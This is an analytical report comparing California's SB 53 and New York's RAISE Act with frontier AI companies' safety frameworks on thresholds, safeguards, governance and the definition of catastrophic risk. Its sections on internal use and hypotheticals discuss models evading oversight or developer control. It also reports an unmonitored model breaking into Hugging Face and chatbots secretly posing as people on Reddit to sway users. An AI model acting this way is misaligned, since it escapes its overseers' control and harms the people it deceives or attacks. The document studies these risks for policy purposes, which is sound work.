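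The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" lets companies set the standard that they then describe themselves as following. They were already borrowing from each other. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. The requirement could therefore tighten without any change in the law, because a developer would find it awkward to ignore a practice all its rivals followed. It could also loosen if the leading companies dropped a practice at about the same time.

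### One threshold from definition to release

Items 2, 3 and 4 follow the order in which a company would use them. A developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies mitigations based on the results, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The Assembly committee based item 2 on documents from Google and OpenAI.

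Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, shows how the three items work together. In the main text of its policy, Anthropic defines the threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain these weapons and deploy them. The company compares what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using online resources from 2023. It assumes they have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

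Even this fairly detailed definition is ambiguous. An appendix to the same policy refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" the weapons. A model that helped people produce a weapon but not deploy it would reach the threshold in the appendix, but not in the main text. When the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic relies on the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

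To apply the threshold, Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested fully. A model qualifies if its effective compute has grown at least fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. Effective compute reflects both the amount of computing and the efficiency of the training methods. Doubling both raises effective compute fourfold, which requires full testing.

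In the full tests, Anthropic staff work out how an attacker might use the model, then test it for the skills the attack would require. They use a version without safety training and try to draw out as much ability as a realistic attacker could. They also forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. Anthropic must then make a convincing case that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If it cannot, as with Claude Opus 4, it treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

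All of this falls under item 2. Item 3 covers the safeguards that follow, which Anthropic calls the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standards. One standard covers theft of the model's weights and the other misuse of the released model. To meet the misuse standard, Anthropic needs several layers of defence and a way to fix newly discovered weaknesses quickly. Its testers, given a realistic attacker's access and resources, must also be highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. Staff also check that the model has not reached CBRN-4, the next threshold, for which these safeguards would be too weak.

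Item 4 covers the decision to deploy. At Anthropic, staff send a report on the safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether to deploy the model. Before going ahead, they share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic can use temporary measures that give the same assurance. If those fail, it must withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one.

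Anthropic could describe this process to comply with SB 53, but another developer could comply with a much weaker one. Suppose a company runs a trial in which 10 of 40 novices complete a dangerous task with the model's help, compared with 6 of 40 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance. Under Anthropic's rule, this result would not show that the model was safely below the threshold, so without better evidence the company would have to apply the stronger safeguards. A rival could require those safeguards only after a trial proves that the model helps, and release a model with the same result without them. Both companies would have described how they define thresholds, assess models and apply mitigations, as SB 53 requires.

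Developers can also choose very different kinds of threshold. xAI's framework, one of the nine in which METR found thresholds, relies heavily on numerical scores. For example, xAI accepts a model for release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures how often the model refuses to help, whereas item 2 refers to thresholds for whether a model "has capabilities" that could pose a catastrophic risk. A model that knew how to make a weapon but almost always refused to explain it would pass xAI's test. The Attorney General could reasonably argue that such a threshold, on its own, does not meet the requirement.

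The mitigation item, item 3, also leaves companies plenty of freedom. It refers to mitigations "based on the results of assessments", but it doesn't rule out exceptions based on what competitors do, which all three companies had in mid-2025. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It first had to establish that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic had a similar exception, which required it to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google wrote more generally that it might not adopt its own protocols unless others in the field adopted similar ones.

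SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews the evidence, but the review does not need the power to stop anything. This makes the requirement weaker than the closest company promises. METR compares it with companies' conditions for halting deployment, which nine of the twelve frameworks contain. Eight also contain conditions for halting development. In mid-2025, Google would make a model generally available only after a governance body had found the safety case adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, but company leaders made the final decision and could accept any remaining risk.

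According to the committee, the July 8 text would have required a developer that deployed a model posing a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for doing so and any limitations in the tests behind the decision. The final law instead requires the developer to describe its general procedure in advance, and does not require it to justify individual decisions.

Anthropic has since reorganised its policy. It announced a third version in February (Anthropic, 2026), and the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports.

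### Third parties and the word "approaches"

The fifth item is about using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and judge whether mitigations work. It does not cover audits of whether a company has followed its own framework.

All three companies made only qualified promises about outside assessment. OpenAI said it would arrange independent tests of a model's capabilities only if it decided a release needed deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It made a similar promise about outside tests of its safeguards. Google wrote that it "may" use external evaluators if it needed their expertise. Anthropic said it would seek advice from external experts and consider outside evaluations when they were available.

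OpenAI's promises and the law both distinguish between assessing risks and assessing safeguards, but the distinction is so obvious that sharing it is little evidence that one copied the other. METR counts outside testing under accountability rather than separately. All twelve frameworks address accountability in some way, but the category also includes purely internal arrangements, such as Cohere giving its chief scientist the final say on whether a product is ready for customers.

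A developer could probably satisfy this item by stating that it does not use third parties. The law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" using them but does not define the word, and deciding not to use them is arguably an approach. In July, the committee described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The final text also requires a large developer to summarise, in its report on each new model, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which could be zero. In finding 1(p), the California Legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, but that safety would partly depend on developers "taking due care".

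The Attorney General could argue the opposite. The July 8 version of this item covered "the extent to which, and how" a developer would use third parties, which plainly allowed a developer to use none. The final item refers only to "using third parties", so perhaps legislators no longer meant to allow that. But they were loosening the wording of the whole list at the time, after trade associations had complained about the level of detail. It would be odd if they had made this one item stricter without mentioning it.

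The law limits this reading by defining a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A company that reported having no thresholds, mitigations or internal governance would have no such protocols, so its document would not count as a framework. A company with all three would still have a framework even if it used no outside testers.

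The word "approaches" also affects how much companies choose to promise. The law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so one that promises outside tests before every release must carry them out. A promise to consider outside tests "where appropriate" also describes an approach but carries much less legal risk, so cautious lawyers are likely to prefer it.

In the comments on the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one reader thought the ban on misleading statements would encourage companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Another replied that they couldn't, because they had to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. A commenter who defended the ban thought the law probably did require "sufficiently detailed" statements, but wanted to see how the state would apply it. The definition of a framework supports that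 reading to some extent, but the removal of "in specific detail" during drafting counts against it.

At least one company has since moved towards more outside scrutiny. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

### Updates and modified models

Item 6 requires a developer to describe how it revisits its framework, including anything that triggers an update, and how it decides whether it has modified a model enough to need new public disclosures.

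A separate clause requires developers to "review and, as appropriate, update" the framework at least once a year. OpenAI had used nearly the same words in April 2025, when it promised to "review and potentially update" its own framework at least once a year. But SB 1047 had already required an annual review in 2024, so the drafters probably did not need OpenAI's framework for the idea.

The law is less strict about publishing changes than Anthropic was. It gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Anthropic promised to publish the new version of its framework, with a log of the differences, before any change took effect, and its board had to approve the change. In mid-2025 Google promised only to review its framework "periodically".

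METR found that all twelve companies planned to update their frameworks, but some plans had very little detail. Cohere and Naver mostly just said they would make updates. Microsoft planned to discuss improvements every six months, and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promised an annual external review.

The rule on modified models matters because developers often improve a model substantially after its release. A series of small improvements could change a model a great deal without the developer ever issuing a new report. Companies already had ways to decide when a changed model needed new tests. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI looked for "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" and for major changes in how people could use a model, such as the release of its weights. Naver planned to test its systems every three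 months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. METR found that nine companies had set out when or how often they would test.

These company rules determined when to test a model, whereas item 6 concerns when to publish disclosures about it. The committee described the July 8 version as requiring developers to explain when a modified model would need "additional assessments" as well as a transparency report. The final version mentions only the disclosures, so item 6 does not require a developer to state when it would retest a modified model.

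Google may since have adopted wording from the law. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company determines whether a later version of a model involves a "substantial modification", a term absent from its February 2025 rules for testing models. Google also considers whether a change could "materially undermine" its reasons for judging the model's risks acceptable. That language closely follows the European Union's code of practice, as METR quotes it, so Google seems to have been writing for several regulators.

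### Security of model weights

The seventh item covers how a developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Drafters took this wording almost unchanged from the July 8 text. The item covers both theft and tampering, such as an employee secretly removing a model's safeguards. It does not cover weights the developer has already released for anyone to download.

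Short phrases in the item also appear in company frameworks. OpenAI refers to "external and internal adversaries", and Cohere's framework, as quoted by METR, mentions "unreleased model weights". These are ordinary terms in computer security, so the overlap is weak evidence of borrowing. Protecting weights was also one of the most common practices, and METR found it in all twelve frameworks except Naver's.

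The companies all aimed to prevent theft of their model weights, but they planned for different attackers. Under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic aimed to protect its weights from organised criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and government hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It expected the work to occupy roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. The standard did not cover attacks by government programmes that specifically target Anthropic or by about ten other groups with the resources of a state.

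Google recommended only the second of RAND's security levels for a model that could significantly help people with few resources cause mass casualties. It accepted that a leak could be "highly damaging" but thought such people probably could not steal the weights. It recommended the fourth level for a model that could fully automate AI research, and stressed that the whole industry would have to adopt that level.

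The statute is harder to apply to insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its standard to exclude "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. These employees are best placed to steal or alter a model. SB 53 mentions "internal parties", so a developer with a standard like this would have to say something about insiders. But if "approaches" means what it seems to mean, the developer could write that it protects against ordinary employees and treats those with privileged access as out of scope.

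Some companies paid less attention to tampering than to theft. In early 2025 Google said its security measures were meant to prevent the "exfiltration", or theft, of weights. By April 2026 it had added "unauthorized modification", the same phrase legislators had used.

### Incident response and internal governance

Item 8 requires a developer to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which it must also report to the state. According to the committee's summary, the July 8 version would have required the developer to name whom it would notify and give a timeline for each step. The committee then added a requirement for developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but did not require them to have that ability. The final list includes none of these details.

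Company plans covered some of the same events. Anthropic promised to run exercises and to have procedures for pausing training, for a security incident involving its weights, and for severe weaknesses in a released model's safeguards. OpenAI required security staff to be on call at all hours once a model reached its High threshold, but had moved away from safety drills because it preferred to test its safeguards continuously. A developer could comply whether or not it ran drills.

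METR did not count incident plans, but it quotes several under accountability and mitigations. Under xAI's plan, the company may contact law enforcement, cut off the users involved, temporarily shut down a system that is making a catastrophe more likely, and later investigate what went wrong. Amazon describes procedures for reported safety incidents, including new ways around a model's safeguards. Many such workarounds would not be critical safety incidents under SB 53 because they cause no injury, so companies' plans could be broader than the statute requires.

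Item 9 requires a developer to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The July 8 list had no such item. Anthropic and OpenAI both used "internal governance" as a heading in their policies, but the term is too common to suggest copying. SB 1047 had also covered the subject, more strictly, by calling for a signed statement of compliance every year.

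METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but the companies gave very different amounts of power to the people responsible for safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions and receives reports of possible breaches. Staff can make these reports anonymously, and reports about the officer can go to the board. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the leaders' decisions.

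The statute does not favour either arrangement. It refers to governance that ensures a company carries out its processes, which is narrower than governance that ensures the processes are good enough. An internal office that only checked whether staff had completed each test could satisfy the statute, even if nobody in the company had the authority to ask for a better test.

### Risks from internal use

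The last item covers catastrophic risk from a developer's own use of its models, including risks from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". An AI company may use a new model for months to write code or run experiments before releasing it. If the model acts against the company's wishes during that time, safeguards that apply only at release will not help.

Among the ten items, the reference to oversight mechanisms most closely matches one company's wording. In February 2025 Google set a threshold for models with enough "stealth" that it could not rule out that they would undermine human control, and it defined stealth as the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". SB 53 used nearly the same phrase in its July 8, 2025 text. The phrase is more distinctive than "internal governance", but it is short, and no committee document credits Google. The bill's sponsors said that its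 requirements on internal use mirrored the working group's report, so drafters may have taken the subject from the report and the example from Google or from general discussion among AI researchers.

In mid-2025 the companies covered this risk only in part. Google planned to monitor the written reasoning of models that reached its threshold when they were used for high-stakes tasks in which they might undermine human control. OpenAI required safeguards against models that act against their developers' intentions (misaligned models) before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at its High threshold for cybersecurity. It did not list this requirement for its High threshold for biological threats. Anthropic required a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

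The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to internal use, but called the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also said the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how confident it needed to be that its safeguards worked. Item 10 requires a developer to describe how it assesses and manages the risk from internal use, but lets the developer choose how much confidence is enough.

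The July 8 text would have required a developer to describe its procedures for testing this risk and to set a schedule, in days, for publishing the results. The final item includes neither requirement. The companies' policies on internal use have continued to change. By April 2026 Google required safeguards before any "high-risk internal deployment" of a model that reached its thresholds for AI research or misalignment. For models that people might misuse to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, it still required safeguards only before external release.

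## What counts as a catastrophic risk in the laws and in company frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they deal with "catastrophic risks", so the definition determines which dangers they must cover. Several companies had their own definitions by mid-2025, but legislators did not use them. The July 8 version of the bill covered risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. New York's legislature had passed almost the same figures in the RAISE Act less than four weeks earlier. OpenAI's definition, published in April, had higher thresholds: thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars.

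### What the definition requires

In the final text, the California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two results. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or someone loses more than $1 billion in property. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

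- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

Legislators did not say how likely a risk must be to count as material. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 60 people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will contribute to a pandemic that kills a million. The expected number of deaths is 30 for the attack and 100 for the pandemic. The attack is clearly a material risk, but the definition leaves open whether the pandemic is one too, because it doesn't say whether the size of a harm can make up for its low probability.

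The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so even a model that has never left the company's servers can pose a catastrophic risk, for example because a thief could copy its weights. The model also doesn't have to be the main cause of the harm. If someone releases a nerve agent made with a model's instructions, that person is the main cause, but the model may still have contributed materially.

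The casualty threshold combines deaths and serious injuries, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would probably exceed it. Legislators did not define "serious injury". Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in share value does not count. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million of equipment and data and takes $4 billion off the victim's market value, only the $300 million counts. It is less clear whether sales lost while the victim's systems are down count as a loss of property.

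Legislators also excluded three kinds of risk:

- risk from information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose AI model)
- risk from lawful activity of the federal government
- harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it

The exclusion for other software adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. The exclusion for the federal government would cover a lawful military operation that used a frontier model, but it does not mention state or foreign governments.

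SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk separately, and its definition covers any foundation model from a frontier developer, including one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An employee could therefore report a catastrophic risk from a smaller model even if the company's framework does not have to address that risk.

### The same words in New York

The amended RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk the same way as SB 53, with the same figures, kinds of conduct and exclusions. Morrison Foerster also describes the two definitions as the same. The laws differ in the text surrounding the definition.

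California's legislators wrote in their findings that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The matching finding in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* omits the examples. California's legislators also told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally. California's finding would help the state's Attorney General a little in arguing that the definition covers some attacks by human hackers, but it could not easily override the phrase "no meaningful human oversight".

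New York has a better process than California for correcting the definition of catastrophic risk. The new New York office's annual report, due from January 2028, must include any updates to the act that the office recommends, and these could include a new definition. California's Department of Technology also makes yearly recommendations, but they do not have to cover the definition.

### How and why the definition changed in 2025

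The July 8 text was broader in most respects. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) set out that text for the July hearing.

| | July 8 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, excluding the value of shares |
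| Occasion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Exclusions | None | Public information, lawful federal activity, some harm involving other software |

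The wording on weapons and on evading control stayed the same. The only important change that broadened the definition was lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50. The committee made this change in July but did not explain it or mention it in its summary of the main amendments.

The July bill also had a drafting problem: it defined a "dangerous capability" separately from a catastrophic risk, with no minimum level of harm. A model had a dangerous capability if it could help a teenager take a school's website offline, because that meant it could "assist in a cyberattack". After the committee's amendments, the bill required developers to set thresholds for such capabilities and report to the state when a model first reached one. Read literally, these requirements could have covered almost any model that writes good code.

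Legislators solved the problem in September by merging the two definitions, so that a capability mattered only if it could lead to a catastrophe. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for the September hearing, lists the merger and the new exclusions among the concessions to opponents.

The merger doesn't explain why legislators dropped cyberattacks that a model only assists. They could have kept the word "assist" in the merged definition, because the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion would already have excluded minor attacks, such as one on a school website. The committee gave no specific reason for dropping it. Legislators may have thought that a human hacker should bear the responsibility, or that hackers already have many useful tools.

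The committee's general justification for the three kinds of conduct was "marginal risk", a concept it took from the working group's report. It means focusing on dangers beyond those of older technology such as search engines. The committee wrote that a search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person in making a new pathogen. This is a good reason to exclude information that is already public.

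The committee's argument about expertise is a poor reason to exclude cyberattacks in which a model only assists a person. The committee pointed out that a large attack once required a skilled computer scientist, and that a model can now write the malicious code and find the weaknesses. A criminal with few skills benefits from that help whether or not the model works alone. The committee also wrote that each kind of conduct on the list once required expert-level knowledge, which is plainly untrue of assault and theft. Its other argument, that models can now commit crimes with little or no human prompting, applies much better to assault and theft.

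### The companies' categories

Companies usually define a risk by what a model can do, and only some specify how much harm it would have to cause. The table lists the main risks in each company's framework and the date of the version used. OpenAI appears twice because it keeps both its Preparedness Framework and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal requirements in California and the European Union.

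| Company | Version | Main risks | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 for weapons; for research, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work, and a higher level |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical; severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
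| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation; severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | The same weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | "Critical capability levels" for each risk |
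| Meta | February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Moderate, high and critical, according to how far a model would enable a catastrophe |
| xAI | August 2025 | Malicious use, including biological and chemical weapons; loss of control | Mainly scores on tests, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

Google's levels show how the companies' approach differs from the law's. In 2025, a model met Google's critical level for cyberattacks if it could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, according to a Google model card that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. A model that cut the cost of such an attack from $2 million to $200,000 would meet the test, even if nobody could say how much damage the attack would do.

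The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm, in a footnote, as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chemical attack that killed 300 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but not severe under this definition. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's thresholds are about 40 times SB 53's for deaths and injuries and 200 times for damage.

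The gap is smaller in practice than in the numbers. OpenAI uses the definition to choose which risks to track, but whether a model reaches a threshold depends on its abilities, not on a forecast of deaths. A model that helps novices make a known biological weapon reaches the High threshold whether the weapon would probably kill 300 people or 3,000. OpenAI also said its safeguards address many harms below the severe level.

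OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is severe, plausible, measurable and novel, and its effects are immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. SB 53 does not require a risk to be measurable, which makes the law broader for loss of control, a risk that is hard to measure. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put several related abilities, such as a model undermining safeguards or copying itself without permission, among "research categories", which the company studied but did not yet fully track. SB 53 treats evading control as one of its three main kinds of conduct.

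SB 53 also covers more kinds of weapons than some companies test for. OpenAI also put nuclear and radiological risks among its research categories. In its newer framework, OpenAI says it builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, because nuclear weapons require classified knowledge and materials that are hard to get. Those are good reasons to think the risk is low, but SB 53 requires developers to address any risk that is foreseeable and material.

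SB 53's weapons category is slightly narrower than Anthropic's in one respect. Anthropic's threshold includes helping someone obtain a weapon, while SB 53 mentions only "creation or release". A model that helped a group steal a finished weapon would clearly fall under Anthropic's policy, and it would fall under the law if it also helped the group use the weapon.

OpenAI's legal framework adopts some of SB 53's wording. Its loss-of-control category includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, the same four crimes the law lists. The framework also refers to more than 50 "fatalities", although the law counts serious injuries as well. A gas attack that seriously injured 200 people and killed nobody would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's. The word "including" before OpenAI's figure means the framework does not rule out other severe harms,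 but the wording could mislead a reader about what the law covers.

OpenAI may soon change its own definition of severe harm. In August, Constantin reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

### A cyberattack that costs $5 billion

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to carry out a cyberattack on a group of banks. The criminal chooses the targets, reads the model's reports and tells it what to do next, and steals or destroys $5 billion in property. This would clearly have counted as a catastrophic risk under the July 8 text, because the model assisted in a cyberattack and the damage was over $1 billion. It probably does not count under the final text, because a human directed the attack throughout.

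The definition refers to human oversight, intervention or supervision in general, and this criminal intervened at every stage. That weakens any argument by the Attorney General that "meaningful human oversight" means oversight by someone responsible, such as the developer. The clause on evading control doesn't help the Attorney General much either, because the model obeyed its user. If the criminal tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the criminal evaded the developer's control more than the model did.

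If the criminal had typed a single instruction and left the model alone for a week, the attack would probably count. Many real attacks would fall between these two examples, and legislators did not say how much human involvement is meaningful.

The risk that a model will help build a chemical weapon, or another weapon the definition covers, counts even if a person directs the model at every stage. A cyberattack on a hospital network or a power grid could kill just as many people, so the size of the harm doesn't easily justify treating cyberattacks differently.

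The categories in OpenAI's newer framework avoid this problem because they cover both attacks that a model makes easier or more harmful for malicious people to carry out and attacks that a model carries out alone. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". If a person still chose the targets and checked the results every evening, it is unclear whether SB 53 would count the attack.

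The law fits an attack by an unsupervised model much better. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring its unreleased model when the model broke into Hugging Face. A break-in like this could involve both an autonomous cyberattack and a model evading control, but it would be a catastrophic risk only if it threatened more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property. Because the definition concerns what a model might do, even a break-in that did little damage could be good evidence of such a risk.

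### Sixty deaths in separate incidents

If three people who do not know each other used the same model to make chemical weapons and each killed 20 people, the total would be 60 deaths, but none of the attacks would meet the legal threshold of more than 50 people in a single incident.

If one group had carried out all three attacks, they would probably have counted as a "scheme" or "course of conduct" under the July 8 text. The final text requires them to count as one incident, which they probably would if they happened at the same moment but probably would not if they happened a month apart.

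The change matters less for weapons than for fraud and extortion. A model that can help someone kill 20 people with a chemical weapon can probably help someone else kill 60, so the developer should recognise a catastrophic risk before any attack reaches the threshold. In fraud and extortion, large losses often consist of many small ones. Suppose a model working alone extorts $1 million from each of 2,000 companies over a year. The bill clearly covered this $2 billion total when it included schemes, but a developer could now argue that these are 2,000 incidents of $1 million each.

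### A model that speeds up AI research

Under SB 53, a model's ability to do AI research is not a catastrophic risk in itself, however much it accelerates progress. A model could do the work of hundreds of AI researchers without helping with a weapon, committing a crime or evading control.

Using a model to build its successor can be part of a catastrophic risk. If the successor might escape the developer's control and cause mass casualties, the developer's use of the first model could materially contribute to that harm. But the developer would need to foresee several steps, and might reasonably say that it could not judge the risk until the successor existed.

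Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all addressed this risk earlier in the process, by setting thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. They worried that a model could improve AI faster than people could make it safe. In its legal framework, OpenAI places self-improvement under loss of control and says its other loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory. SB 53 doesn't require a separate threshold for AI research, so a developer could comply by writing about loss of control in general. This is one of the clearest gaps between the law and leading companies' practice.

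### Mass manipulation

SB 53 does not cover a model that secretly persuades millions of people to change their votes, even though this could do great damage to a democracy without injuring anyone or destroying property. If the campaign also provoked a riot in which 60 people died, the death toll would meet the law's threshold, but persuasion is not one of the listed kinds of conduct, and it would be difficult to describe it as murder or assault by the model.

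Manipulation for money can be covered, however, because the list includes "theft by false pretense". For example, an autonomous model that deceived a bank into transferring $1.5 billion would be covered.

Legislators knew about the political risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed propaganda and election deepfakes at length, and described a secret experiment on Reddit in which chatbots posed as real people to try to change users' minds. It warned that such exploitation, at scale, could undermine democratic institutions, but the bill it was analysing did not include this risk.

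A few months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had similarly removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead address the risk by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and monitoring how people use its products (Fortune, 2025). The risk then returned as harmful manipulation in OpenAI's legal framework, which also has to satisfy the European code of practice. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers for the risk. It argues that monitoring a released model is more useful than testing for manipulation beforehand, because the danger lies in how people organise a campaign. That argument is reasonable, but it means that even a company that lists the risk may have no threshold at which it must act.

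### Weapon instructions that are already public

If a model repeats instructions for a chemical weapon from a public website, the risk from that information does not count as catastrophic. This exclusion applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot rely on it just because a rival's model gives the same answer.

Most real cases would be less simple. The committee described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens, explained how to make them, and named DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. Someone could probably have found many of these facts separately in scientific papers and on company websites, so a developer could argue that the information was public. The better reading is that a plan combining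 the facts, with answers to a novice's questions, is not in a "substantially similar form" to the separate sources. The committee's comparison between a model and a search engine supports this reading.

Unlike OpenAI's baseline, which is fixed at the tools available in 2021, the law's baseline moves as more information becomes public. If someone gets a dangerous recipe from a model and posts it on a website, the recipe might then fall under the law's exclusion for public information. The Attorney General could argue that the source is still a foundation model. If a court disagreed, each such post would widen the exclusion.

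The committee also described a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours, the system generated 40,000 possible chemical warfare agents, some of them new. Some of this information was not public, but SB 53 would not cover such a system, however dangerous, because a system built only to design molecules is not a general-purpose model. Newsom had warned about smaller, specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047.

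### The case for and against numerical limits

A numerical threshold makes it clearer which harms a law covers than SB 1047's undefined term "mass casualties" did. A threshold of 50 people also gives every developer the same minimum. Without it, a company could adopt OpenAI's higher threshold for severe harm and say nothing about an attack that might kill 500 people.

The limits also keep the law from covering everyday harms such as biased decisions and ordinary fraud, which need different rules. In their September letter, trade associations asked for a "brightline threshold" for the bill's whistleblower rules and complained that the phrase "specific and substantial danger" was subjective. The definition of catastrophic risk only partly provides such a threshold, because a developer still has to decide what is foreseeable and material.

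The main argument against the laws' numerical thresholds is that developers cannot test for them. A trial can show whether a model helps novices complete more steps in making a weapon, but not whether the weapon would kill 45 people or 55, which depends on the weather, the target and nearby hospitals. A developer has to make a rough forecast from its test results, and a company that wants to avoid a legal duty can choose an optimistic one. The thresholds in company frameworks are easier to test, but each company sets its own.

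SB 53 partly combines the two approaches. The law's figures define which harms a developer considers, and the developer's own thresholds determine when it acts. A forecast that is off by a few deaths should then rarely matter, because the AI abilities that could lead to 45 deaths are mostly the same ones that could lead to 55.

Numerical thresholds are a bigger problem when a serious harm involves no deaths or property loss. Changing the 50-person threshold would not make the definition cover election manipulation, and lowering the $1 billion threshold would not make it cover a human-directed cyberattack. To cover either, legislators would have to change the list of conduct, and for manipulation they would also need another measure of harm, such as the number of people affected.

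The dollar figure's real value will also change, because legislators did not link it to inflation, unlike the dollar amounts in SB 1047. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in 2035 will be worth about $744 million in 2025 dollars. The definition will then cover somewhat smaller disasters, while the casualty figure stays the same.

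## The documents companies published to meet the law

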